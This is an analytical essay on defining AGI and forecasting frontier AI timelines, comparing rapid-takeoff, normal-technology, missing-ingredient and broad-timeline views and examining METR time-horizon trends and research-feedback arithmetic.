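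Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. They add that longer conversations or expert interrogators might make it harder to pass.

Very little changed when a machine passed the Turing test, which people had discussed for 75 years. The following month, some commentators described a different model, OpenAI's o3, as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the excitement to o3's skill at searching the web and using other tools, which the Turing test does not measure.

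The AI effect only partly explains this, because it applies only to people who would have accepted the test in 2015 but rejected it in 2025. Critics had complained since at least the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled, and anyone who already held that view could dismiss the result without changing their mind.

### Capability that outruns adoption

A laboratory could build an AI able to do most jobs and find that hardly any employer was ready for it. Other companies would still have to turn it into products, retrain their staff and reorganise their work, and governments might have to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity and computers took decades to spread this way. They give medical research as an extreme case. Society won't let AI freely run large experiments on people, so no AI can do the whole of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. On this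 view, the economy would look much the same on the day AGI appeared and would only look different long afterwards.

Somebody watching only productivity and wages might conclude that AI was failing shortly before it succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on a "productivity J-curve", in which companies pay for reorganisation first and benefit later, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Patel speculates that if AI did 99% of a job and a trained person had to do the last 1%, the rest of the work would depend on that person, who could command very high pay until AI learned the last part and the pay collapsed.

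But AGI might be able to manage its own adoption. Patel points out that when a clever, experienced immigrant arrives, nobody has to work out how to fit them into the economy. Tomašev and colleagues also think adoption could suddenly surge if common standards made agents almost free to install. Both points are more convincing for office work than for medical trials or building sites, where AI would still need permission and physical equipment.

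### A contract that depended on AGI

The vagueness of AGI causes problems when a contract depends on it, as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, used the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had six members when VentureBeat described the arrangement, would decide when a system met that definition. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion on these terms and, according to Fortune (2025), reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

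OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have tried a more measurable standard in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a news report that, under an agreement from that year, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but OpenAI might have met this standard without AGI, for example by selling enough advertising.

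On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft, at a reported rate of roughly 20%, until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and to models meant only for internal use, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to other models and products would last until 2032 regardless. OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in the panel verifying AGI, while Microsoft stood to gain if it did not. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use.

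In a joint statement published by Microsoft on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. New terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April made both irrelevant. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

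Just over four months later, OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, and perhaps a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the dispute over Astra. The April agreement also made other changes, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so the AGI clause may not have been the main reason for it. Still, two companies with a lot of money at stake and unusually good access to the models preferred fixed dates.

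### What a forecasting question counts as AGI

Forecasters trying to predict when AGI will arrive need a criterion that outsiders can check, and exams are convenient for this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Suppose an AI passes the required exam next year, so the forecasting question resolves "yes". The same AI might forget everything it learned at work last week and botch a simple pilot experiment, and most people might not call it AGI. A forecaster could, without contradiction, have given a 95% chance to the exam result and a 10% chance to most AI researchers agreeing that AGI had arrived. The headline "Forecasters expect AGI next year" would hide the difference between these two forecasts.

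Forecasting questions can also be too strict. If one added a requirement for a robot that could assemble furniture, it might stay open long after AI was running most offices. A question about whether most researchers will say that AGI exists would avoid both problems, but the answer would depend on opinion, which the AI effect or good marketing could change. Forecasts of AGI are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the question counts as success.

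### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is not a milestone, and they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could be sure whether they had succeeded, because a bomb explodes, and its use had immediate consequences. AGI would have no such clear sign of success, and its consequences would not be immediate.

Their argument is based on problems with three ways of defining AGI. A definition could measure effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, but these depend on how society uses AI and become clear only after years of adoption. It could require that the AI understand the world as people do, but nobody can reliably observe that. Or it could rely on test results, but companies can train a model to pass a test without making it useful. They think that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect,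 and that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

This seems right about announcements but less convincing about milestones in general, because some narrower changes, such as Toner's example of fully automated AI research, would be both visible and important. One way to recognise such a change is to ask whether a company would rather lose all its staff or all its AI. This test is stricter than asking whether the company depends on AI. Most companies depend on electricity but would give it up before their staff, because electricity alone produces nothing. A company would keep its AI over its staff only if the AI could do more alone than the staff could without it.

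The test has a flaw, however. According to a September 2026 essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, companies that reorganise around AI let their old skills and backup procedures decay, so they may become unable to work without AI before it passes any agreed threshold. A company might then prefer to keep its AI partly because its staff had lost skills. A fairer test would compare against what the staff could do before the company adopted AI.

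People also have to define a functional test in advance. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But according to The Decoder, they plan to define what that means when they get there, which would make the new goal as easy to redefine as the old one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this position than their title suggests. They accept that AI might come to improve itself without limit, and they want early warning systems for it. They object that definitions of AGI don't track self-improvement, since a system could meet a definition while far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition. Functional tests at least measure the change in question. Different companies would pass them at different times, perhaps a software company years before a hospital, and regulators could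 prepare for each industry without first deciding when AGI arrived.

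## The main views of where frontier AI is heading

Whether people recognise AGI when it arrives depends partly on how fast it comes, and well-informed people's estimates of that differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even very capable AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and others think today's methods lack something essential. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to pick a date, and people should plan for that uncertainty.

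### Rapid takeoff through automated research

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might come to surpass people. In one ending the race continues, and in the other it slows down. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Many readers took the title as a firm date. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

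Their reasoning depends on AI research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Unlike a better tractor, a better AI researcher can help build its successor. Suppose each step of progress would take a year at the original pace, but completing a step doubles the speed of research. The first step takes 12 months, the next six, then three, then one and a half, so four years' worth of progress takes less than two years. Real progress could be much slower than in this example, because good ideas may become harder to find and experiments need chips as well as researchers.

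The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this would probably happen in 2027. The forecast was prompted mainly by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the project had reported that its forecasts had hardly changed.

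If they are right, the leading company may barely need human researchers by 2028, and by 2035 the world will have changed more than it did during industrialisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has not softened his view since. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year.

If companies automated most of their research and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the mechanism. So far the evidence supports it. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though its estimate of the current speed-up was rough, at about 1.3 to 3 times. The dates are harder to test than the mechanism. If the predicted developments did not happen in 2027, that would count against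 the dates, but it would be much weaker evidence if companies or governments had deliberately slowed down, as the group is urging them to, because the forecast assumes that nobody does.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published an alternative view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed the world. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Because the word "normal" caused confusion, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

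*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and diffusion comes when most firms use the tool. A company might train the model in a few months, but diffusion may have to wait until sceptical partners, insurers and judges are persuaded. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor put the lag between capability and adoption at decades. A model's test results are a poor guide to adoption because, as Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* point out, they don't show whether products built on the model are useful.

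This argument seems weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model before anyone else has it, and doesn't need a regulator's permission to let the model write code. Narayanan addressed this case in a Substack note about Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. He recalls that a year earlier, people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all code. Many teams have since reached that point. They ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

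Narayanan argues that AI takes over whatever people can specify as a task, which leaves people with the work between those tasks. An engineer might no longer write any code but still have to notice that the customer has asked for the wrong program. He therefore expects humans to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. He also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual researchers have become more productive. AI could slow it further, because people who use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

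On this view, AI in 2028 may do most office tasks that are clearly specified, without a sudden collapse in employment. In 2035, hospitals, courts and schools would still be far from finished adopting it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different.

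He says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself without human help. In his note he calls this kind of closed loop a more important target for regulation than the computing power a model uses. So he doesn't rule out the AI Futures Project's scenario, and he agrees that it would break his framework, but he doesn't think that automating tasks leads to it.

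The note predates the October and November results, and METR's report weakens one part of it. Narayanan had warned against inferring faster progress from automated research, but METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. He could fairly answer that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where he would expect AI to improve fastest. Someone who still needed people for the work between those tasks could accept both METR's estimate and Narayanan's conclusion.

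### A missing ingredient

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He left Meta to build an alternative at his company AMI Labs. On 12 October 2026, after the AGI claims about Astra, he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would not come from language models. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report, gives his reasons. Language models learn to predict the next word, which works well for mathematics and programming, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the physical world is not predictable in this way. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do a new task without training.

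LeCun's remedy is a "world model", a system that learns physical laws and causes well enough to predict what its actions will do. A robot with a good world model could work out, without trying it, that pulling the bottom plate from a stack would bring down the rest. The teenager has already had 16 years of practice at moving around in the world, but LeCun could reply that language models lack exactly this practice.

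Marcus thinks AI's recent successes come from fields where a computer can check the answers, and that they may not carry over to other fields. After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the new system could be a real step towards AGI or have no generality at all. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate.

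Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result amazing but did not change his mind. He pointed out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was astonishing but generalised to very little.

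Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI (post quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree more than they seem to. Both expect AI to do well where answers can be checked, and much of AI research can be. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster or a new training method raises a model's score, though it is much harder to check whether they chose the right experiments to run. If AI can make rapid progress mainly on the checkable parts, Yudkowsky is right to worry even if Marcus is right about medicine. Marcus's point about human guidance applies less well to the Navier–Stokes proof, which an internal OpenAI model found.

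Others who think something is missing emphasise learning on the job. François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, which suggests that a model with encyclopaedic knowledge may still lack the most important ability. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents would need about a decade before they could work like employees, partly because they couldn't keep learning from experience and weren't good enough at using computers.

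A year later, Karpathy's list looks shorter because Astra is already good at operating a computer. Learning that lasts remains a more serious gap. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, praised Astra's results on its games, but keeping notes during a game differs from getting better at a job over six months.

People who hold this view would expect language models in 2028 to be even better at mathematics and programming but still unable to handle an unfamiliar kitchen or learn a job as an apprentice does. Their expectations for 2035 depend on whether somebody finds the missing ingredient. Karpathy's decade would end then, so he at least allowed for capable agents by that date. Somebody could find the ingredient next year, so the view is less of a forecast of slow progress than people often assume.

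Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". LeCun's lack of concern about extinction is a little surprising. Doubts about language models are a reason to expect less danger from them, but he is trying to build something that would overcome their limits.

A language model that learned a new job over several months, or that controlled an ordinary robot in strangers' homes, would count against the view that current methods are not enough. An early test may come in 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, told Patel that by then he expects AI to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But LeCun could object if engineers had trained the robots specially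 for laundry. Supporters of the view might also call every successful addition to a language model, such as a better memory, the missing ingredient, which would make the view impossible to refute.

### Deliberately broad forecasts

Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should stop choosing between short and long timelines for transformative AI. By this he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years after he wrote the essay in 2026.

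Ord argues from expert disagreement rather than from a causal story of his own. Smart people from many fields still disagree after seeing much the same evidence, so anyone with a narrow forecast must be very sure that the others are wrong. Many of these people are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord cites a forecast in which Kokotajlo named 2028 as the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks a sensible policymaker would summarise this as having no idea when it will happen, which is closer to the truth than "four years".

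Ord's figures imply about a 10% chance of transformative AI by around 2029, about 20% by 2031, and somewhere between 20% and 50% by 2035. No single outcome could refute a forecast this wide, although transformative AI in 2027 would count against it. Evidence strong enough to end the disagreement among experts would also count against it.

Kokotajlo's forecast moved sharply in November, which shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. But Patel reports that late that month Kokotajlo still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. They meant an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Both thought the danger was serious enough to need a plan.

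Even a clear result might not settle their argument. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60% and a reader starts out thinking the two men's views are equally likely to be right. If the explosion happens, the reader should consider Kokotajlo's view three times as likely to be right as Erdil's, because he gave the event three times the probability. If it doesn't, Erdil's view becomes twice as likely as Kokotajlo's, since Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. A 2028 without an explosion would therefore be evidence against rapid takeoff, but someone could still reasonably take Kokotajlo's view seriously.

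### The questions that divide them

The table separates four questions that people often treat as one when they argue about timelines. The answers are simplified, and people who share a view don't always agree on every answer.

| | Rapid takeoff | Normal technology | Missing ingredient | Broad timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do benchmark gains carry over to messy work? | Enough to speed up AI research | Only partly, because a good model is not yet a useful product | Mainly where a computer can check the answers | Too uncertain to rely on |
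| Can AI automate AI research? | Yes, probably in 2027 | It can do the tasks, but people remain the bottleneck | Probably not without new methods | Perhaps soon, perhaps much later |
| How fast will institutions adopt AI? | This matters little at first, because AI companies adopt their own models | Over decades in safety-critical fields | This is not the main obstacle | The plan should allow for both |
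| Are current methods enough? | Yes, or enough to build AI that finds better ones | This does not decide how fast society changes | No | Nobody knows |

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) has some of the best evidence on messy work. It compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

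Naam finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, which makes benchmark trends less reliable for predicting when AI can do a researcher's job. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, and time horizons doubled twice a year, real work would only be about two and a half years behind the benchmarks.

Whether current methods can lead to general intelligence may matter less than LeCun and Marcus suggest. The AI Futures Project's forecast could hold even if language models need further breakthroughs to become generally intelligent, provided they become good enough at research to find those breakthroughs. If AIs doing research discovered a better way to learn from experience, LeCun could have been right that this was missing and still be surprised by how soon it was found.

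More than one of these views could also be right at once. AI might automate research in 2028 while most hospitals still use software from 2026. The rapid-takeoff view would then seem right to people inside the laboratories but not to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a comfortable middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They may be right about AI's long-run effects, since people either remain in control of the process or they don't. But someone could still give each view a 30% chance and plan for both.

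### Planning without a date

Ord warns against two common mistakes. One is to use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is most convenient. If a volcano near a town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the town's mayor can't ignore it just because experts think it may stay quiet. The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. By the time everyone agrees that transformative AI is coming, only crude and hurried responses may be left.

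Ord cites a forecast in which Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of transformative AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

The world may also look very different when transformative AI arrives. In 2028 the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably still be familiar. By 2035 a financial crash might have bankrupted today's leading companies, China might have overtaken the United States in chips, and unemployment might have reached double digits. Ord therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on today's politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please those now in power.

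Slow projects also deserve more attention than people who expect AGI soon tend to give them. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from first plan to real effect. He gives a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields, organisations and doctorates can be worthwhile for the same reason. He thinks governments and most of society should prepare more for early arrival, while AI safety specialists may already be focusing on it too much.

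In the comments on the essay, one reader agreed that forecasts should be broad but argued that most people working on the problem should still focus on short timelines. These views are compatible. Suppose there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. If an hour of work does the same good whenever AI arrives, 80% of the expected benefit comes from the longer timelines. But if hardly anyone is ready for early arrival, and an hour spent preparing for it does more than four times as much good, short timelines should get the effort. Ord accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can sometimes outweigh the chance that a slow project comes too late. He and the commenter disagree largely about how much more good an hour of work on short timelines does. Someone who now thinks early arrival is as likely as not would agree with the commenter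 even if that work did only slightly more good per hour.

The commenter also thought that work aimed at short timelines would generally do little harm if timelines turned out long. Another reader doubted this, because companies such as Anthropic have used the possibility that AGI is close to justify building frontier AI, which may bring AGI closer. Ord worries about a loss of credibility. Most people hear a named year as a deadline, so he expects some to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without incident, even though the scenario never presented that year as certain.

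Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, starts out much more worried than Ord but reaches a similar position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to the November forecasts by treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thinks a plan that assumes the crucial events won't happen in 2027 is as bad as one with no fallback if they don't. A company that spent all its money on emergency security for 2027 and had none left in 2029 would fail this test, as would a government that scheduled its first serious review for 2030.

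## What trends and research feedback can and cannot predict

Even a plan with no fixed date needs some idea of how fast AI is improving. Forecasters usually estimate this by extending a trend, by judging how much AI speeds up its own development, or by combining the two. These methods can be informative about the next year or so, but they are much worse at predicting whether and when progress will level off.

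### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

Suppose a measure of AI ability has been doubling every four months. It might go on doubling for many years, or it might be on a logistic curve, which starts out like exponential growth but levels off as it nears a ceiling. The number of people who have caught a new virus often follows such a curve, because the virus eventually runs out of people to infect.

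Call the ceiling L, and let E be the exponential that the curve matches at the start. The height of the logistic curve, y, is then

y = E / (1 + E/L)

While E is tiny compared with L, the denominator is almost 1, so y is almost equal to E. Once E is far larger than L, y is almost equal to L. The shortfall is the share of E that the curve is missing, 1 − y/E, which equals (E/L) / (1 + E/L). Dividing y by L gives the same expression, so the shortfall equals the fraction of the ceiling that the curve has already reached.

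At 10% of the ceiling, then, the curve is only 10% below the exponential. If the ceiling were 100 hours, the curve would be at 10 hours when the exponential was at 11.1. The growth rate falls by the same percentage, as the table shows for a measure that initially doubled every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until the curve reaches half its ceiling |
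|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | – |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months | already past it |

AI measurements are far too noisy to reveal a 10% gap. The top of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 times its bottom. Estimates of growth rates are more precise, but still not precise enough. METR (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days from its original set of tasks, with an interval of 162 to 223. A 10% slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to about 218 days, which is still inside that interval. Detecting a slowdown is slightly harder than this comparison suggests, because nobody knows the true exponential. Researchers fit one to the same data, so any slowdown also tilts the fitted line a little.

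A trend that looks cleanly exponential in December 2026 could therefore still be a curve that reaches half its ceiling in early 2028 and 90% of it about a year later. The trend gives no reason to expect such a curve, so evidence for a ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the supply of chips and electricity.

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the choice of scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where each unit always represents the same difference. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the trend curves upwards on a graph in hours but is a straight line on a graph that counts doublings. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% will flatten out however much the models improve.

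A trend can also change because the mix of things it measures changes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

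### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend in AI forecasting. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced it to express AI ability in units people understand. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a smooth curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

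A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, so a company could not leave it to do an employee's job for that long. The model may also finish such tasks in a fraction of the 12 hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. Raising the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 therefore required tasks about a tenth as long, or 3.4 halvings. On that curve, each doubling in length cuts the odds by about a third, so the model would still have about a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. The same curve puts 99% success at tasks of about 20 seconds. That extrapolation probably shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows why a programmer who can test the result and try again may be very happy with a model that a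 hospital would consider too risky to use.

The 50% and 80% time horizons don't always grow at the same rate. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about six and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about 55 minutes. Between the two models, the 50% horizon nearly doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by about a quarter. The confidence intervals are wide, so some of the difference may be chance.

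METR published its latest update on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He says the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would grow less than fourfold a year.

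Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their update that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Few tasks in the previous set were still hard for models. Cotra counted only 19 that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR had also often guessed how long people would need for the long tasks, because nobody had been timed on them. The new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of the open-ended tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments.

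In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these weaknesses matter by rerunning the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even though a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that affected some horizons more than others would be more serious. For example, the doubling time could be wrong if METR had tended to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

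*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were only slightly harder for them than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easy stretch may make later doublings look easier than they are. But the leading models are now well past that stretch, and their time horizons have been doubling faster than before, so their underlying ability has presumably been improving faster too.

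### Extending the trend to a year of work

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and some forecasters have treated a model's ability to complete tasks of roughly that length as a sign that AI can replace programmers. When a model will reach this length depends on the starting length and how fast it doubles. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings from 16 hours and about nine from 4 hours.

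| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | about 7 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours | about 9 | 36 months | 63 months |

Counting from December 2026, the answers range from April 2029 to March 2032. The starting points are illustrative, but a gap like this is realistic because one forecaster may use a 50% success rate and another a stricter one. Starting instead from the working week that Faisal reports for Astra, taken as 40 hours, and using a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date would be August 2028. Analysts who agree that growth is exponential can therefore differ by more than three years.

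The time horizon required for full coding automation is just as uncertain. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) lowered his estimate of it from three years of work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, this change alone made his forecast date about six months earlier.

Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon still works at such lengths. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long project can often be divided up, and almost every project that occupies several people for years has to be. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, teams of AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size. She suspects this won't quite work, because projects go better when everyone understands the whole,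 and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, on this view AI could become able to do a year's work long before a trend line reached 2,000 hours.

### When faster researchers mean faster progress

AI research feedback could make the trend steeper, but speeding up one part of research speeds up the whole by less. If AI makes a share s of the work u times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

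speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

A research project might take ten days, with six spent on coding and analysis and four on waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The share of time spent on coding and analysis, s, is then 0.6. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the six days shrink to 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the other four days would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

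This sort of bottleneck already occurs in ordinary software companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, has applied the same reasoning to AI companies. If work other than coding used to take half the time and is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double a company's output of useful code. A company that reports a much larger increase in code output either has sped up the other work too or is writing a lot of code that has little value.

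But s, the share of the work that AI speeds up, could also grow. If AI learned to review code and plan experiments too, s might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and doing that share ten times faster would make the whole project 5.3 times faster. Widening the range of work AI can do may therefore matter more than making it faster at what it already does.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a looser model, in which extra work by researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. She starts from AI progress that is twice as fast overall and works backwards. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter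 equally, so that progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' work. A two- to threefold speed-up then needs four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times as much.

She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, which is far more useful than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees have informally reported a similar gain of about 12 times, but their reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was small and coarse, and that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

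The strict bottleneck and Cotra's square-root rule give fairly similar results now but very different ones later. The table compares how much each would speed up the search for better methods, ignoring that ideas get harder to find.

| How much faster AI makes the work | Strict bottleneck, s = 0.6 | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |
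| 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 32 times |

Present measurements are too rough to distinguish 2.2 from 3.2, or an early logistic curve from an exponential. The important disagreement is about what happens later.

Faster progress also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research 30% faster. If each improvement requires 20% more work than the last, it will take less time to achieve, and progress will accelerate. If each requires 40% more work, it will take longer, and progress will slow down even though AI speeds up research more than before.

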